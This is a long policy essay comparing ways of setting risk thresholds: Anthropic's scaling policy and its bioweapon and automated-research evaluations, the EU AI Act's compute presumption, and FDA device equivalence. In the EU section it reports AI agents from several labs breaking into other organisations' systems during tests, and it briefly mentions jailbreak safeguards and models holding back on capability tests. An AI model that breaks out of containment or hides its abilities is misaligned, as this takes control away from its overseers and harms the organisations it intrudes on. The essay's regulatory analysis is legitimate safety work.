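The tests concentrated on biological weapons. They included question sets on virology, sessions in which experts probed the model for dangerous advice, and a test of whether it could design DNA orders that would get past DNA manufacturers' screening. The most informative was a small controlled trial, which Anthropic described in the system card, the technical report it publishes with a model's release. People had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude Opus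 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the internet-only plans an average score of 25% and the plans written with the model 63%. Anthropic calls the ratio between these scores uplift, and here it was about 2.5.

Using a simple model of how weapons plots succeed, Anthropic estimated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would add minimal risk and five times or more would add significant risk. The result was slightly below 2.8, but the groups had only eight to ten people each. If the control group had nine members, one of them scoring 23 points lower would have pushed the ratio over 2.8. Nobody could check the model against real plots, and a written plan still has to be turned into a working weapon.

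Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed level 3, and that it might remove the safeguards if later tests showed that the model didn't need them. This uncertainty was enough under the policy, which applied level 3 to any model that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. One reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached level 3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but the two cases differ in what Anthropic could tell other people about the danger, which became important later.

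The safeguards were narrow. Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers in real time and block those that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that consistently get dangerous answers across a long series of questions. It did not try to stop one-off jailbreaks or to hide single facts anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

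To protect the weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. Some were standard, such as requiring two people to authorise access. A less usual one limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Because the weights are so large, Anthropic hopes this will make copying them slow enough for somebody to notice. The controls are aimed at criminals and other attackers without state backing. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had amended a footnote so that level 3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The earlier wording had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but its timing invites the suspicion that the firm couldn't have met the old standard.

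The safeguards also covered only the systems that someone had thought to include. Contractors used Anthropic's models without working bioweapon filters from the month level 3 came into force until April 2026.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's rule put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release a model with fewer safeguards, so unclear evidence counted against them. They had to show that the model was well below the threshold, and they couldn't do so for Opus 4.

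Whether "cannot rule out" is a sensible standard depends on how much of a burden the safeguards impose. Anthropic's classifiers used only moderately more computing power and blocked some harmless questions. Those drawbacks are small compared with a biological attack, so even a slight chance of danger justified the classifiers, and the standard was reasonable. But suppose the only adequate safeguard is to stop training for a year, and that stopping does a tenth as much harm as it would prevent. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 10%, and a result like the one for Opus 4 is no longer enough to decide whether to stop. This problem was always likely to arise at Anthropic's higher levels, because the safeguards become more burdensome just where the company would most like to err on the side of caution.

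A further difficulty arises when every new model falls in the doubtful range. NIH's doubts shrank as results came in, because the mouse experiment answered a question that did not have to be reopened. Anthropic reports that its doubts have grown. Its newer models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

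A threshold no longer distinguishes between models once developers cannot show that any new model is below it. Level 3 becomes the default, and developers must then assess models against the next threshold, where the same problem can arise. By February 2026 it was arising with the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it would not depend on that judgement alone.

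### How the policy changed

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In the old one, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The new policy splits that promise into steps Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry. The company says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

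Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the doubtful results had weakened its case for action by others, since it is hard to persuade a government to act when a model may or may not have crossed a threshold. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for higher levels. According to a RAND report it cited on protecting model weights, the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

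The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adds the argument that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument may be right, but any company in the race could use it to excuse any release.

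Some of the changes since 2023 weakened a commitment, some replaced it with something softer, and a few added a check that wasn't there before:

| Earlier commitment | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| Plan the company's finances so that it can afford a pause | Anthropic had dropped this by March 2025 |
| Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | A promise to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, and freedom to pause at other times |
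| Define safeguards for each higher level | Strong arguments for safety, with no fixed list of tests or safeguards |
| Safeguard targets that bind the company | A published "roadmap" of goals, which Anthropic grades itself on |
| Reports centred on each new model | Risk reports every three to six months, covering all released models and some internal ones |
| No power for the company's oversight trust to demand outside review | The trust can demand it, and approves the reviewers (since April 2026) |

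Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has, or is about to have, a model above the threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic rarely knows what its rivals are developing internally, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions are met. The promise doesn't apply when rivals are close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous.

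### A threshold met by expectation

The threshold for automated research became the first real test of the new policy. Under the July version, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. "Dramatically" means at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

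Anthropic's example shows how demanding this is. In it, computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which is a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 81/3 = 27-fold, which is three normal years' worth of algorithmic progress.

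Researchers have to speed up by more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that only labour speeds up. On that assumption, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times as much, after an allowance for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Self-reports like these are weak evidence, but they explain why the policy's threshold is based on progress rather than productivity, because a company could make its researchers several times as productive and still fall short of it.

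In the public version of its August risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that an overall speedup of more than two seemed plausible.

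METR read both the public and private versions of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, it agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed by July. METR objected less to Anthropic's conclusion than to how comfortable the public version made it sound, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

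METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day and examined how fast the company was moving by the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Their main measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

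Those numbers can't establish whether the company is above or below two. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. It also depended on models that outsiders can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump followed by normal progress, but that the recent internal models make that reading untenable.

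Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. That concern is legitimate for a dangerous technology, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement. METR was not paid for the work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

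Five days later Anthropic announced, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the versions of the prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its general pace of progress, not by what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that this model had probably not crossed the threshold.

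The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect". Including expectations makes sense, since benchmark scores show how fast research was going some months ago, and a company that waits for them will always be late. Berg and his colleagues likewise didn't wait for a laboratory worker to be infected. But Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and its forecasts are among the material it redacted from METR's assessment. Outsiders therefore can't challenge the company's opinion as they could a measurement. The opinion is still more believable than an expectation that the threshold was far off would have been, because it went against the company's interest in looking safe.

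The policy also doesn't clearly cover cases where a threshold is met but no model crosses it. It requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. But a company's pace of progress isn't a property of any single model. Anthropic's general plans for the threshold include outside review, so a review may well happen, but someone who wanted to avoid one could argue from the text that it isn't required.

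Meeting the threshold has milder practical consequences than reaching level 3 used to have. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its important AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for bad behaviour by people or models. It also plans more ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. It recommends that any developer at this point make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers and the developer's own most trusted insiders could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has not promised to stop if it can't make that argument itself. In the filing, it said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

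### Confidence and adjustment

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the problem starts with thresholds themselves. They examined five companies' frameworks, including Anthropic's, as of early 2025. Their paper is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though the series presents its authors' views and not the institute's.

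Their main point is that a test of a dangerous skill can show only the minimum skill a model has. A model that fails may have more skill than the test brought out, because the testers used poor prompts or because the model held back. A framework that treats "no threshold reached" as "no stricter safeguards needed" therefore mistakes a lower bound for an upper one. Collman and colleagues show this by putting missing words back into the companies' sentences. For example, they add "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its weaker safeguards are appropriate for its current models.

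They also object that the frameworks list known dangers but make no allowance for unknown ones. Anthropic had committed to showing that it was not overlooking any substantial threat, yet it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood that risk well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that not understanding a risk is no evidence that it is small. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including risks they have missed, and to stop when it exceeds the benefits. They say a guess is enough at first, as long as others can see and criticise it.

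The part about tests seems right, and Anthropic's experience since then supports it. The request for a total is harder to satisfy. The 1975 reactor study had far better data, yet its reviewers thought its error bands were much too narrow, and a company's figure for dangers it hasn't thought of would be even less reliable. It would still be useful to know whether a company that calls a risk "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million.

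Anthropic has made some concessions to its critics. It has promised to disclose in its risk reports if it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even when competitors' models are just as dangerous. It also admits that it can't say in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Anthropic takes that as a reason to keep the policy flexible, while Collman and colleagues would take it as a reason to stop.

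Flexible rules have some advantages. If NIH had been unable to revise its 1976 rules, biologists would have spent years doing harmless work in sealed cabinets. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Oxford-based research organisation GovAI thinks it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

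NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules because experiments had shown the hazard to be smaller than feared. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its evidence on biological weapons had become less reassuring than in 2023, and it gave up its firmest promise because it doubted it could keep that promise alone. Outsiders can check NIH's reason by examining the mouse experiments. To check Anthropic's, they would have to know what the safeguards would cost, what competitors would do and how hard Anthropic had tried, and most of that information is inside the companies.

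Who makes the change also matters. NIH was not neutral, because it wanted the research to go ahead, but it wasn't competing with the laboratories it regulated. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic itself recommends that, across the industry, third parties decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

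## Training compute as a stand-in for danger: the EU's threshold

Anthropic's safety levels depend on tests, so the company must train a model before it can learn which level applies. EU lawmakers wanted a rule that would identify the most dangerous models sooner. They had no track record to consult, but they could use training compute, which every developer knows before releasing a model and usually before finishing its training.

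The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, focused on particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and barely covered models with thousands of uses. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose models. It sets modest duties for all of them and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Companies that provide those models must assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

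### The presumption and how to contest it

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Applying that definition directly would mean testing every new model against the best ones. The article therefore adds a presumption that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes this as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing.

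The presumption assumes that more compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous. There is good evidence for the first assumption. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because it is linked to benchmark results. The second assumption is closer to a guess, as was the use of evolutionary distance in the recombinant DNA rules of 1976.

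The main advantage of a compute threshold is that companies know early whether a model will cross it. The Act explains, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, that training takes considerable planning, so a provider should know before its model is finished that it will cross the threshold. The provider then has two weeks to tell the Commission. It must also submit its compute estimate and the method it used, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

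A provider whose model crosses the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument must be about what the model can do. The provider could show, for example, that its model did far worse on standard tests than other models of its size.

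The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. An annex to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, lists what it should consider, including the number of parameters (the weights), the quality or size of the training data, and the compute. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also lists benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market. A panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a model it should examine. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

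So the rule can be corrected in both directions, but it is easier to correct when a harmless model is above the threshold, because the company has every reason to contest the classification. If a dangerous model is below the threshold, the Commission has to notice it, and the company has no reason to help.

### Estimating the compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

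training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter, for a total of about six.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. It has 405 billion parameters, so

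6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model five months later. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network. The formula needs this smaller, "active" number:

| Model | Parameters counted | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? |
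|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion (active) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, counted wrongly | 671 billion (all) | 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 and a third of the amount that triggers the presumption. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through a problem step by step before answering. On mathematics and programming tests it rivalled o1, then OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. The presumption did not cover R1, although lawmakers had this kind of model in mind when they wrote of the most advanced capabilities. The Commission could still have designated it based on the benchmark results.

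The Commission relies largely on the provider's own figures. It could check them against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran and the speed they sustained. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, that comes to about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, within a fifth of the other estimate. But this check also depends on the company's records. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute.

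### Where compute and capability come apart

Once a model like R1 is in service, it improves its answers by using more computation on each one. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 500-token answer from a model the size of V3 takes about 3.7 × 10^13 operations. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 40 times as much. The answer may be much better, but the training compute is unchanged. The compute that DeepSeek used to train R1 to reason does count toward the threshold, because the Act's preamble includes computation used to improve a model before release.

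A developer can also get a capable model with little compute through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose the teacher is the size of Llama 3.1 and writes a trillion tokens, and the student has 30 billion parameters. Writing the tokens takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, and training the student on them takes about 2 × 10^23. The preamble counts both, since it mentions synthetic data, but the total is only a tenth of the threshold. The student also benefits from the teacher's training, which took 38 times as much compute as that total.

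The Commission's July 2025 guidelines partly address this. Technology's Legal Edge interprets them to mean that a smaller variant of a general-purpose model is also general-purpose. This brings the variant under the Act's modest duties but doesn't settle whether the heavier ones apply. It also helps less when a different company develops the student model, because that company may not know how much compute went into the teacher.

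Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, raises the question of who is responsible for the result. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The company's duties then cover only the modification. The one-third threshold is indicative, not strict, and it doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later changes count as part of the same model's lifecycle.

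The one-third rule was meant to spare small businesses. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that many European firms only adapt existing models and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". That is sensible for a firm that trains a model on its product catalogue. But a third of Llama 3.1's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25, which is more than the threshold for a new model. A company could use as much compute to modify Llama as DeepSeek used to train V3 and reach only 9% of Llama's training compute.

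The rule also misses the removal of a model's safeguards, the modification that safety researchers worry about most. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on 100 million tokens of dangerous material takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, and the one-third mark is some 50,000 times higher. Compute is a poor proxy here because how much of it a change takes has little to do with how dangerous the change is.

### Which way to move the line

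Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. If that continued for three years, a model that once needed 10^25 operations to train would need a 27th as many, or about 3.7 × 10^23. The Commission would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models of the same ability.

More companies can afford very large training runs, so the 10^25 threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by GovAI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. To keep that number small, the Commission would have to raise the threshold.

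Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the worry is that a model can help somebody make a weapon, the existence of better models doesn't matter, and the threshold should fall. It should rise if the aim is to watch the most advanced models, where nobody yet knows what can go wrong. The Act leans towards the second aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. According to the text in *Article 51*, the Commission is to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", but the reasons given there, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, apply equally well to the first aim.

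A threshold could also rise automatically as training runs grow. GovAI's forecasters expected a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far to catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would be easier to administer. But a developer planning a training run would have to guess how large its rivals' runs would be, and a dangerous model could drop out of the rules because another developer had trained a bigger one.

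The Commission has so far left the threshold at 10^25. Its research centre has looked into it, and in October 2025 the Commission released six reports by outside experts on how to categorise models, including one on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025).

The exact number of models above the threshold in 2026 is hard to determine. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. If the number has grown steadily towards GovAI's forecast for 2028, it will be roughly 50 to 80 by the end of 2026, and some of those models won't be on sale in the EU. Many developers keep their compute secret, so Epoch looked for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest model known to be above the threshold. This method estimates compute from capability, which is the reverse of what the Act does, and both estimates can be wrong for an efficient model like R1.

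### Tests that reached the outside world

The threshold lets regulators identify a model early, but the Act may not let them do much about it until the model is on the market, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before then. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporarily trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An example would be a company trying an unreleased recruitment tool on real applicants.

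The drafters seem to have pictured either a test that stays in the laboratory or a trial that a company deliberately runs outside it. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests, though nobody had planned a real-world trial. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape.

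Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, reads the EU's AI Act narrowly. He told Euronews that it "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also concludes that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels quoted by Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, finds no consensus. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on the market.

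The Commission reads the exemption more broadly. An official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told Soares that providers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

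This second argument seems better. If the Act applies only when a model escapes, a developer can't know at the start of a test whether the test is exempt, because that depends on whether the containment holds. An obligation to assess risks throughout the model's life avoids this problem, because the Commission could ask whether the company took reasonable care before the test, whatever happened during it. But the argument still has to be reconciled with the wording of Article 2(8), and it is weakest for a research model the company never intends to sell.

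Some lawyers think the Act can reach such models too. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) examines arguments for and against covering models that a company uses only internally. According to a summary by Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, one argument for coverage is that the Act applies when people in the EU use a system's output, and these could include the developer's own staff. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is out of scope. The question matters for the Hugging Face case because OpenAI found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role.

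On the narrow reading, developers have the most freedom when they know least about what a model will do. The Act's reporting rules also do them little harm if a test goes wrong. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar future incidents may escape the requirement. If they do, a regulator trying to build a track record would lose some of the most informative cases.

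### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Later that month, the Office sent leading developers its first formal questions about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

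OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their incidents. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, which according to Uuk covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. Soares writes that the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape, in May, that involved the software library RubyGems. This suggests that the Commission was already applying the broad reading to reporting.

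On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which is the argument based on the model's whole life. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The companies could then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, whose ruling would set a binding precedent on what the exemption covers.

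### Compute as a first filter

The threshold is easier to defend if regulators use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. Developers publish a huge number of models, and an office with a few dozen evaluators can't test them all. Compute is easy to check and hard to change at the last minute, and it lets a university or a small firm know that the heavier duties don't apply to it. A benchmark score has none of these advantages. The regulator has to wait for the finished model, and a developer can stay below a given score by training its model to do badly.

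Missing a dangerous model at the first filter does more harm than catching a harmless one, because the next stage can exempt the harmless one. This is an argument for setting the threshold fairly low, keeping the first duties light, and using the power to designate smaller models when their benchmark results justify it. Designation suits a case like R1 in 2025, because outsiders knew how capable the model was within days of its release. It is less useful for a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

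California's threshold is ten times the EU's. SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers that took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. Llama 3.1 is above the EU's threshold but would need about 2.6 times as much compute to reach California's. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

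The revenue test spares start-ups that couldn't afford a compliance department, but revenue doesn't show how dangerous a company's model is. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell yet could train one of the largest models in the world and face only the lighter duties. A company whose sales rise sharply in January could avoid the heavier duties until the following year. The EU has no revenue test, so a small company with a very large model has the same basic obligations as Google.

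The two laws also differ in how easily officials can change a threshold that proves wrong. The Commission can adjust its threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's technology department will review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass.

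## Approval by likeness to an approved product: medical devices and the EU code

Regulators can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but someone still has to judge each one. They can save work by approving a new product if it is similar enough to one already on sale, which makes similarity to a precedent the legal test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used such a rule for medical devices since 1976, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers introduced a narrower version in 2025.

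### How the 510(k) route works

Before 1976, American companies could generally sell a medical device without prior FDA review. That year, Congress divided devices into three classes by risk. It wanted companies to show that each device in the riskiest class was safe and effective, a process called premarket approval. For most medium-risk devices, a company only has to notify the FDA in advance and show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market, known as the predicate. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

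The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an independent review that the FDA requested, gives the legal definition of equivalence. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and the same technological characteristics. If its materials, design or energy source differ significantly, the company must instead show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. The FDA can ask for clinical data when it thinks they are necessary.

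If a manufacturer makes a new model of a hospital pump that delivers drugs into a vein, and the new model has a longer-lasting battery, the manufacturer has to show that the battery works safely but doesn't have to justify pumping drugs into a vein. This saves a great deal of work when the old pump has served patients well and only the battery has changed.

Since 1990 the law has explicitly allowed a device cleared through the 510(k) route to serve as a predicate for the next one. Device C can rely on device B, which relied on device A, which was on sale before 1976. When the FDA first classified the pre-1976 devices, its expert panels considered the risks of each type and did not assess individual products. A chain of equivalence can therefore end at a product that no regulator found to be safe.

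### The ancestry of a hip implant

The ASR XL, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, was an artificial hip in which a metal ball turned in a metal cup. Metal-on-metal hips were in the riskiest class, but Congress had let some types in that class use the 510(k) route temporarily. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for ending the arrangement. The FDA still hadn't finished in 2008, when it cleared the ASR XL without a clinical study.

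Two months later, Australia's joint replacement registry reported that an unusually high share of patients with the implant needed another operation. DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the implant needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in August 2010. By then about 93,000 people had received either the ASR XL or a related version that resurfaces the hip joint, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. Both versions had also entered the European market by claiming equivalence, as *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* recounts, although the FDA did not approve the resurfacing version.

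*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA records to trace the ASR XL's predicates back more than five decades, through 95 devices. DePuy based its claim of equivalence on the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its ball. Each feature resembled one in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate", according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013).

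The chain ended at three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because their recipients needed repeat operations much more often than patients with other hips. The oldest devices in the ASR XL's chain therefore had a bad track record, but under the law a device's legal status determined whether it could serve as a predicate. The head of the FDA's device centre said in 2012 that the agency had to accept an eligible predicate unless it or a court had ordered the older device off the market. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) points out that even a device its maker had voluntarily recalled could qualify.

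Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, because the higher rate of repeat operations was already visible in the Australian registry after nine months. A small trial could have missed it, since it would not have had a whole country's hip replacements for comparison, as the registry did. Learning how the three original hips had performed did not require a trial.

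Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe how small differences can accumulate over repeated clearances until a device has little in common with its distant ancestors. They traced the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, to 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories, including those for operating tables and surgical gauze. This shows how little we may learn about a device from the word "equivalent" after enough steps, but it doesn't show that the robot was unsafe. Lefkovich and Rothenberg also cite a study of surgical robots' ancestry which found that only 7.3% of the clearances included clinical data.

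Citing more than one predicate seems to be a warning sign. A research brief from the University of Minnesota reports that devices that did so were more likely to be recalled. One possible reason is that two parts with good records can still damage each other when combined.

### The case for replacing the route, and the FDA's defence

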